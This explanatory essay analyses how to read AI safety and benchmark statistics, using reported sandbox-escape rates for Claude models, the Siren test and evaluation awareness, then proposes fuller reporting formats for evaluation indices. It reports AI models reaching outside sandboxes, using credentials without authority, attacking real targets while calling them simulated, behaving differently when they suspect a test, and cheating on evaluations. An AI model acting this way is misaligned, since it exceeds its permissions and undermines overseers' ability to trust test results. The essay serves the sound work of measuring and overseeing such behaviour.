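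The details belong in the system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the card's numbering, in which section 6.5.1 covers sandbox escapes.

### What counts as an event

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, calls the events "escapes", which could mean several things. Another Anthropic test, Siren, shows how much the meaning matters. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and left something outside the sandbox that would help complete the task. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that Siren has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and treats it as separate from the test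 behind the 3.1%.

As 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, explains, Anthropic distinguishes between trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authority. It calls the last of these misaligned use. The rates for the newer models (Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series) differ enormously:

| Event | Test | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside, or trying to | Siren | 21–32% |
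| Using outside credentials or files | The system card's test | 3.1–5.1% |
| Using them without reasonable authority | Siren | 0.6–1.6% |

Mythos 5.2 escaped in 3.1% of scenarios, but Siren suggests that it may also have reached outside in some of the other 96.9%. In Siren's scenarios, which are different, the newer models reached outside a fifth to a third of the time, and only 2% to 8% of those cases ended in misaligned use.

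An operator whose sandbox runs alongside other customers' data has reason to count every attempt, because one that finds nothing could succeed if repeated later. The narrowest definition is better for judging whether a model respects limits, but someone has to decide what a reasonable reading of the task allows. The 3.1% excludes unsuccessful attempts and may include uses that a reasonable person would excuse.

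### What the percentage is a share of

According to Faisal, the system card's test had more than 1,800 scenarios. If there were exactly 1,800, with one run each, Mythos 5.2 used outside material in about 56, Opus 5.5 in about 59 and Mythos 5 in about 702. The two newer models therefore differ by three or four scenarios.

If Anthropic ran each scenario several times, the percentage could be the share of all runs with an event or the share of scenarios with at least one. For a model with a 3.1% chance of an event on each run, five runs per scenario would give 3.1% on the first measure and 14.6% on the second.

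A denominator can also include cases where the event could hardly have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access. After finding the fourth, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe.

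Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider scan included so many transcripts with no sign of internet access. Its first stage flagged only 9.2 million for a closer look. The sandbox test deliberately creates the opportunity, so its 3.1% is a rate among tempting situations, not among all tasks.

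### Intervals for 3.1%, 3.3% and 39%

The simplest 95% interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly near zero. For a rate of 3.1% in 100 scenarios, it runs from −0.3% to 6.5%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of independent scenarios and *z* is 1.96. The table shows the interval for 1,800 scenarios and for smaller tests with the same percentages.

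| Independent scenarios | Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) | Opus 5.5 (3.3%) | Mythos 5 (39%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1–8.6% | 1.2–8.9% | 30.0–48.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.2–4.4% | 2.4–4.6% | 36.0–42.1% |
| 1,800 | 2.4–4.0% | 2.6–4.2% | 36.8–41.3% |

Even 100 scenarios would show that Mythos 5.2 uses outside material less often than Mythos 5 in this test. With 1,800, we can also say that Mythos 5's rate is between 10 and 16 times as high.

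None of these sample sizes is large enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5. With 1,800 scenarios, the true rate for Mythos 5.2 could be anywhere from 1.3 points lower to 0.9 points higher than the rate for Opus 5.5. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points would require about 120,000 scenarios per model.

Comparing the two models scenario by scenario would not support the ranking either. The best case for Mythos 5.2 is that Opus 5.5 failed in every scenario where Mythos 5.2 did, plus four more. The models would then disagree on four scenarios, all in the same direction, and McNemar's test would give *p* = 0.125. Because the published percentages are rounded, the gap could be five scenarios at most, which would give *p* = 0.06.

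Claude Sonnet 5.5 used outside material in 5.1% of scenarios. The 2-point gap between it and Mythos 5.2 is about three standard errors, so the difference looks real if the scenarios are independent.

### Whether the events are concentrated

The 56 events may well not be independent. They could be scattered across the whole test, or most could come from one kind of sandbox with an especially obvious hole. An operator would want to know which, because one hole is much easier to close than many.

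Suppose the system card's test used 26 kinds of sandbox, as Siren did, with about 69 scenarios for each. The formula for repeated runs also applies to scenarios that share a kind of sandbox. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the variance of the average rises by a factor of 1 + 68 × 0.1 = 7.8, so the 1,800 scenarios carry only as much information as about 230 independent ones. The interval for Mythos 5.2 widens to 1.5–6.2%, and its lead over Sonnet 5.5 shrinks to about one standard error.

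In the extreme case, all scenarios with the same kind of sandbox have the same result, so the test has only 26 independent results. The intervals are then 0.5–17.8% for Mythos 5.2 and 22.9–58.0% for Mythos 5. They still don't overlap, so the large improvement over Mythos 5 holds even under this assumption.

Several events can also occur in the same run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave several models internet access and tested their hacking abilities. Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity organisation, reports that AISI logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI describes the 19 as a count, not a rate. Dividing it by the number of runs gives 16%, but only 8% of runs contained an unsanctioned action.

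Neither percentage describes Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 actions. Those 17 occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### How severe the events were

The AISI incident also shows that a rate can hide differences in severity. Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations outside the test. A few weeks later, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low severity in that model's system card. A run from either case would add one to a count of runs with at least one unsanctioned action.

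If we multiply the rate of events by their average severity, Mythos 5.2 does better than Mythos 5 unless its events are at least 12.6 times as severe on average (39 ÷ 3.1). Siren gives some reason to doubt that they are. Misaligned use fell from 25.8% of scenarios with Mythos 5 to 12.7% with Mythos 5.1 and at most 1.6% with Mythos 5.2, so the improvement isn't limited to events that a reasonable person would excuse. But misaligned use is a category and doesn't measure harm.

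The test is also too small to rule out rare severe events. Even if none of the 56 events was severe, the true rate of severe events could be as high as one in 600 scenarios, by the rule of three.

### How the test differs from real use

杨 reports Anthropic's warning that Siren's results are not probabilities for real use. One reason is that the scenarios are meant to be tempting, and small changes in the instructions have large effects. Faisal reports that naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules about its limits made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. For the newer models, the rate fell from 21–32% to about 2% or less.

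Other parts of the prompt raised the rate. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed it by at most 6 points. A company that gives an agent broad authority and no stated limits could therefore see a very different rate from one that writes the rules down, even with the same model and sandbox.

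The models in Siren also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Siren's rates for Mythos 5.2 describe that underlying model, not either product as sold.

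### Suspicion of being tested

A test also stops representing real use if the model recognises it as a test and so behaves differently. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from the system card, which covers whether the model acted on the possibility of a test rather than just considering it. Investigators examined the model's internal states in transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test shaped what the model did. The judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema notes that these shares don't show whether the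 awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose the 96% also applied to the sandbox test. Only 72 of the 1,800 scenarios would then be free of suspicion, and anywhere from none to all of the 56 events could have happened in them, so their rate could be anything from 0% to 78%. If we use the 43% instead, 1,026 scenarios would be free of a test-driven choice, and the upper limit would fall to about 5%. The upper limit depends heavily on which figure we use, but both figures come from other tests, so neither limit is an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

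A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better, though better behaviour is the more obvious worry. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

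They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model can also believe it is in a simulation when it isn't. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because a model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched would also behave well then.

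The fall from 39% to 3.1% therefore has at least two possible explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. On Siren, 杨 reports that Anthropic thinks training on boundaries may have helped but has not fully established the cause. Both explanations could be partly true, and a confidence interval can't distinguish between them.

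### Why complete records would not close the gap

Complete records of all 1,800 scenarios would settle several of the earlier questions. They would show where the events were concentrated and how severe they were. They could also correct for a different mix of situations, up to a point. The rate in real use is:

rate in use = sum over kinds of situation of (share of real tasks × chance of an event in real use)

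The shares have to come from data on real use. If one real task in 1,000 involved a weak sandbox with something useful outside, and the 3.1% still applied, an event would occur in about one task in 32,000. Reweighting by kind of sandbox would make the calculation more detailed, but the test provides no rate for kinds of situations it didn't include.

The last term in the formula is the harder problem, because the test measures the chance of an event only *in the test*. Suppose an invented Model K uses outside material in 3% of tempting situations, whether or not it is in a test, while an invented Model L does so in 3% of tempting situations in tests and 30% of the same situations in real use. If their failures in the test follow the same pattern, K and L produce the same distribution of records, so no calculation from those records can tell them apart. A million more scenarios would only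 narrow the interval around 3%.

Splitting the records by whether the model mentioned a test would not solve this either. A model may fail to mention a suspicion that still affects its behaviour. The scenarios that seem least like tests may also differ in other ways, such as having a less obvious hole in the sandbox. A better experiment would change only the signs of a test and keep the task, the sandbox and the temptation the same. Even that would show only the effect of the signs the experimenters thought to change.

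### Anthropic's own reading

Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

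The risk rating depends on more than the sandbox results. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating from "very low" to "low", although that model's rate of misaligned use in Siren was half that of Mythos 5.

In its assessment of the four earlier incidents, Anthropic argued that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for hacking tests but less reassuring for Siren, where the tasks were routine software work and the newer models still reached outside in at least a fifth of scenarios.

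Anthropic also points to the safeguards in its products, where the evidence is stronger. Siren's combined protections were clear rules, a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on actions before they run. With all three in place, no model reached outside more than 3.7% of the time. Mythos 5 still had a misaligned use rate of 0.1%, and the other five models had none. These results come from the same test, so they have the same problem with suspicion, but a check that blocks an action doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

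Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that one group of unwanted actions, all aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That is less than a thousandth of the model's 12.7% rate of misaligned use in Siren, but the two rates count different events and have different denominators. A long task can involve many completions, and at 100 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 1% of tasks. The monitoring figure also leaves out any actions the monitor missed.

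## Publishing an index together with its instrument

A publisher already knows most of what a reader given only a percentage has to guess, such as how many runs there were, which tasks went wrong and what happened in the worst failures. The publisher can fit this information on about a page and keep the headline number at the top.

### A specimen report

This example describes an invented Model M, which does office work for an online shop. The test has 400 items: 200 customer questions, 100 refund requests and 100 changes to customer records. M attempted each item five times.

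| Entry | Model M | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 92.0% (95% interval 89.8–94.2%) | Whether M does better overall than another model on this mix of work |
| Formula and version | 50% questions, 25% refunds, 25% records; version 1.2 | Whether two published scores are comparable |
| Items, runs and settings | 400 items, 5 runs each, default effort, November release of M | Whether the result applies to the model a buyer would use |
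| Score by kind of task | Questions 96%, refunds 92%, records 84% | Which work to give the model |
| Repeated runs | 85.5% of items right all five times, 96.0% at least once | Whether to let it work alone, and whether retrying helps |
| Severity of failed runs | 150 mild, 8 moderate, 2 severe | Which actions need a person's approval |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of runs | €521 | How much money to hold in reserve |
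| Severe cases | Two, described one by one | Which safeguard to add |
| Check on the scoring | People reviewed all 160 failures and 200 random successes and changed nothing | How far to trust the automatic scores |
| Item-level records | Scores for all 2,000 runs, full text for 100 items | Whether the result holds for a different mix of work |

The tail measure assumes a loss of €2 for a mild failure, €50 for a moderate one and €5,000 for a severe one. The worst 1% of runs are both severe failures, all eight moderate ones and ten mild ones. With one fewer severe failure, their average loss would have been €271, so a reader needs the counts as well.

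Both severe failures happened while M was changing records. In one, M deleted a folder it had been told to archive. In the other, it merged two customers with the same name and overwrote one's payment history. A rule that M can't delete or overwrite anything without approval would have stopped both. Nobody could have worked out that rule from the €521. Each failure happened on only one of its item's five runs, so a test with a single run per item would have had a 64% chance of missing both.

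Even after the scoring check, the rule of three allows for up to 1.5% of the recorded successes to be failures that the automatic scoring missed. A 1.5% error rate would lower the index by about 1.4 points.

### Three decisions

Suppose the shop is also considering Model N, which scores 90% on the same version.

| Kind of task | Weight | M | M, right all five times | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50% | 96% | 92% | 87% |
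| Refunds | 25% | 92% | 85% | 92% |
| Records | 25% | 84% | 73% | 94% |
| Index | | 92% | 85.5% | 90% |

The shop wants a model to tidy its customer records overnight, unsupervised. A manager looking only at the index would choose M, but N scores 10 points higher on records, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. M's two severe failures are weaker evidence for choosing N. Even if N had none in its 500 runs on records, its true rate could be as high as 0.6%, which is above M's observed 0.4%.

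The shop also requires a model to be right all five times on at least 90% of refund items, because customers with the same case must get the same correct decision. M was right all five times on only 85% of these items, with an interval of about 77% to 91%, so the shop has no good grounds for approving it. M's index and its average on refunds are both 92%, which could be mistaken for meeting the standard.

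Readers can use the index to correctly answer a third question, which is whether another company should switch to M. The company now uses an older model that scores 75% and costs the same to run. Its staff check every draft before it takes effect, its requests come in the same mix as the test, and each failure takes up three minutes of staff time. Switching to M would cut failures from about 250 to 80 per 1,000 requests and save 8.5 hours. The other entries in the report are unlikely to change that decision.

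### Lessons from official statistics

Statisticians faced these problems long before language models existed, because governments rank countries on qualities such as competitiveness and innovation. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission. It sets out ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results, and recommends documenting the choices made at each step.

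One step is to test how far the results depend on the builder's choices. The handbook recommends varying the weights, the components, the scaling and the method of averaging, then publishing each country's rank with the range that results. For M and N, the calculation is short. M leads by 9 points on questions, ties on refunds and trails by 10 on records, so:

M's lead = 9 × weight of questions − 10 × weight of records

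With the published weights, M leads N by 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 points. With equal weights, N leads by 0.3. If every possible set of weights were equally plausible, M would come first in 47% of them. An accurate ranking would therefore list both models as "first or second".

The handbook also warns that an average lets a strong component compensate for a weak one. A geometric average, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, reduces this effect. With two equally weighted tasks, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric average of 30, while scores of 50 and 50 average 50 either way. The choice of average hardly matters for models that score above 80% on everything. The geometric averages for M and N are 91.9% and 89.9%, almost the same as their ordinary averages.

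If good answers to customers can't make up for damaged records, the index needs a rule that stops a high score on one kind of task from offsetting a low score on another. The simplest rule sets a separate minimum for each kind of task. The OECD describes a more elaborate method that uses only the ranking of countries on each indicator, but it becomes slow to compute when there are many countries.

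Another step, which the handbook calls "Back to the details", is to break the index down into its components. Its running example is an index of technological achievement on which Finland scores 74 and Japan 70. On patents, Finland scores 19 and Japan 100, while on university enrolment in science and engineering, Finland scores 100 and Japan 36. A minister in either country would learn much more from these component scores than from the four-point gap in the index.

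The analogy with countries is limited because a benchmark score has sampling error, unlike a country's recorded patent count. An AI index should report that error alongside the sensitivity analysis.

### What evaluators publish now

The current push for item-level records in AI goes back largely to *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023). One of its examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin. In another, an AI system outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that replaced its radiologists based on the average would have missed those cancers.

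Burnell and colleagues made four recommendations:

1. Break results down by the features of a task that affect performance, and explain any averaging.
2. Design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and label each item with them.
3. Release every recorded result for every system on every item.
4. Release information about each item, including its labels.

Burnell and colleagues cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. One reason is that cleaning and documenting the records takes work and earns little credit. Another is that researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish a follow-up first. Burnell and colleagues suggested that funders require grant recipients to release the records, and that results have their own identifiers so that other researchers can cite them.

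Official guidance has since moved in the same direction. The draft guidelines announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 advise evaluators to consider publishing item-level results alongside averages, and describe releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the group behind Rabanser and colleagues' study of agents asked NIST to go further by making several runs a basic requirement and having reports include each task's variation between runs, the worst outcomes and the spread of severity.

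In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, published its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It asks evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance and to check automatic scoring against human judgements. But it mainly covers tests of capability. It leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it is less useful to the publisher of a behavioural index than its title suggests.

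NIST has also tried building an index that readers can break down into its parts. Its ARIA programme combines expert annotations and feedback from human testers in a tree. Readers can start with the overall score and move down to specific behaviours (GovCIO Media, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). When NIST (2025) reported on the pilot, it was still working out how to weight the branches and carry uncertainty up to the overall score.

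Actual practice is a long way behind the guidance. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. Their system traces each score to its source. For example, a reported 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" turns out to be its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version, as run by Artificial Analysis. They found that:

- 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that someone would need to rerun the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer.
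- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.
- In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold.

Information missing from the database may appear in a developer's own documents. The threshold also doesn't account for sampling error, and on a 100-item test, chance alone can produce differences that large. Still, so many records are incomplete that most readers have no practical way to find out why two scores differ.

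Much of the data came from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository that opened in February 2026. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the repository accepts incomplete records, and contributors can add a model's output for each prompt. Accepting incomplete records makes contributing easier, but it also means that results may lack item-level data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that releasing such data should be the default, because nobody can use a test's averages alone to assess whether it is valid.

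### Response matrices

The natural format for item-level results is a response matrix, with a row for each model, a column for each item and a score in each cell. It lets a reader compare two models item by item, find questions that every strong model gets wrong, and recalculate the average for a different mix of tasks.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* is a matrix of model results on a set of 2,500 expert questions. It covers 1,792 of the questions and 19 models, mostly from 2025. Only 39% of its cells contain a result, so models have about 700 scores each on average.

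The gaps make the ranking beside the matrix risky to use. It orders models by their average score, so a model could rank higher only because its results cover easier questions. Two of the 19 models average exactly zero, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking averages 24.1%. The zeros seem more likely to reflect a small number of recorded answers than complete failure. The solution is to compare two models only on the questions both have answered, which requires the matrix rather than the averages.

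Each cell in the Stanford matrix is also just right or wrong, with no count of repeated runs.

### Private items

The most serious objection to full release is that published questions end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well because they have seen the answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to keep part of a test private, but adds that holding back a small part won't help much because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training.

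The private items also help detect leaks. Suppose M's publisher had released 100 randomly chosen items a year earlier and kept 300 private. If a later model did much better on the public items than on the private ones, leaked questions would be a likely cause. Given M's variation between items, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the gap exceeded about five points.

Releasing the answers can reveal questions that were meant to stay private. The Stanford matrix omits the question text because the owners restrict access to it. But it includes the correct answers and samples of the models' responses, and some models restate much of the question before answering. A publisher with private items should therefore release only an identifier, the kind of task, the scores and the severity of each failure. Readers can use these to recalculate almost every number in M's report, but not to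 check whether the scoring was right.

Someone outside the company has to do that check. ISED distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer should each get. For M, the public would get the specimen report and the table of scores, an independent evaluator would get all 400 items and the transcripts, and the developer would get the transcripts of the severe failures. The same division works for tests about weapons or hacking, where the questions could be dangerous.

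Private items can still leak during testing, because an evaluator who sends them to a model on its developer's servers also shows them to the developer. In July, NIST (2026) began a programme that avoids this by having developers submit their models for testing on hidden data in NIST's own closed environment. NIST publishes the results, but the programme so far has only a few datasets and tasks.

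### The cost of repeated runs

At about $10 per task, which is what Claude Opus 5.5 cost on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort, M's 2,000 runs cost $20,000, compared with $4,000 for one run per item. The extra runs lower the headline number's standard error only slightly, from about 1.3 points to 1.1.

The objection therefore holds for the index, but the repeated runs also showed that M is right all five times on only 85% of refund items, and they made the severe failures more likely to appear. A publisher with less money could run every item once and repeat only the kind of task where consistency or severity matters most. Running the record items five times and everything else once would take 800 runs and cost $8,000. The publisher should then report which entries come from repeated runs.

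### Choosing the headline in advance

More measures also give a publisher more to choose from. While accurately reporting the same results, M's developer could publish the index with its present weights and announce that M is in first place, and N's developer could weight the three kinds of task equally and announce that N is in first place.

Social scientists have the same problem with surveys, because they can combine several questions into one index in many ways. In *10 Things to Know About Indices*, Kuzushima argues that combining them is still useful because averaging two equally noisy measures of the same thing halves the variance of the noise, and testing one index avoids the false alarms that come from testing every question. As a safeguard, Kuzushima recommends registering the formula before collecting the data, ideally as code, and explaining any later change. One team, for example,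 had registered a method called factor analysis, found that missing data made it work badly, and openly switched to a simple average.

An AI evaluator can do this just as easily. Before the first run, it would decide on the formula, the number of runs, how to treat timeouts and which breakdowns to report. It could still explore the data afterwards and label those findings as exploratory. Registered plans are rare so far. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the field for a link to one was empty for every benchmark.

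Registering a headline measure only prevents the developer from changing it after seeing the results. The measure can still be a poor choice, and the developer may have run private tests before registering anything, so independent access to the items also matters.

### Tiers instead of ranks

Many readers need some ranking of models, because a buyer has to pick one and a regulator has to decide which to examine first. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations, and those in policy roles wanted clear conclusions because they had little time for technical detail. The system therefore shows a plain-language summary of each record by default and offers researchers the full settings.

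A ranking is reasonable when the gaps between scores are large compared with their errors. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, giving a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A model with 87 right answers would have an overlapping interval and might be no better. But overlap is only a rough test. If the two models got 830 and 870 right out of 1,000, their intervals would still overlap slightly, but the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

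Tiers avoid suggesting more precision than the data has. The OECD handbook shows each country's components in five tiers, from well below average to well above. But a cutoff at 80 separates nearly equal scores such as 79 and 81. Grouping models that are statistically indistinguishable doesn't solve this, because a score of 92% may be indistinguishable from both 90% and 94% even when those two clearly differ from each other. There is then no consistent way to form the groups.

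Tiers are more useful when each one corresponds to a decision. For unattended work on records, a tier could require a success rate of at least 90% and no severe failures in 3,000 runs, which would put the upper limit on the severe failure rate at about 0.1%. M would meet neither requirement. The tiers still have cutoffs, but these now depend on the work rather than on which models happen to be in the table.

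### When an index becomes a target

Publishing an index changes what developers do. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Pavlus describes how poor results on a US government speech benchmark in 1987 helped dry up funding for AI, and how a neural network's success on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012 helped bring it back.

A developer who wants a higher score will look for the easiest way to get it. In M's index, one more point on questions adds 0.5 to the total, and one more point on records adds 0.25. If both take the same effort, the developer will work on questions, even though all of M's severe failures are in records.

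A developer can also submit a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it, and LMArena changed its rules. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but a reader of the leaderboard could easily have assumed the score was for the released model. The specimen report names the exact release to prevent this confusion.

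A model can also raise its own score by cheating. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it found examples of cheating in its own evaluations by using AI tools to search the transcripts. A cheating run can look like a success in the table of scores, so an evaluator has to read what the model did.

Keeping items private, replacing old ones regularly and publishing a version number all make an index harder to exploit, but none of these helps if the index is weighted towards the wrong behaviour.

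### When only the number is available

Sometimes a publisher won't or can't release more. That isn't evidence of a bad result, since the test may contain dangerous material, but it does limit what a reader can conclude. Take an index of 92% with no other details:

1. Find out what counted as a success, which version of the index and the model the score comes from, and who ran the test. Without these, don't compare the score with any other.
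2. Look for the number of items and calculate an interval. With 100 items, 92% means roughly 85% to 96%. If the number of items is unknown, treat small differences between models as ties.
3. Work out how badly the model could do on one kind of task. If the task makes up a share *w* of the test and the overall score is *S*, its score could be as low as (*S* − 1 + *w*) ÷ *w*. For a quarter of the test, that is 68%. For a task that makes up 8% or less, it is zero.
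4. Assume that any of the failures could be severe. The overall failure rate of 8% is the only upper limit that the index provides, and it applies only to tasks like those in the test.
5. Ask the publisher for the scores by kind of task, the results of repeated runs and a description of the worst failures. A publisher can usually provide these without revealing any test items.
6. If the answer is no, test the model on your own work. Thirty varied tasks without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 10%, which is enough to rule out a bad mismatch but not a rare disaster.

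A reader who has only the number can reasonably use it to draw up a shortlist or to choose a model for work that someone checks. The number alone isn't enough to justify letting a model delete records unattended.
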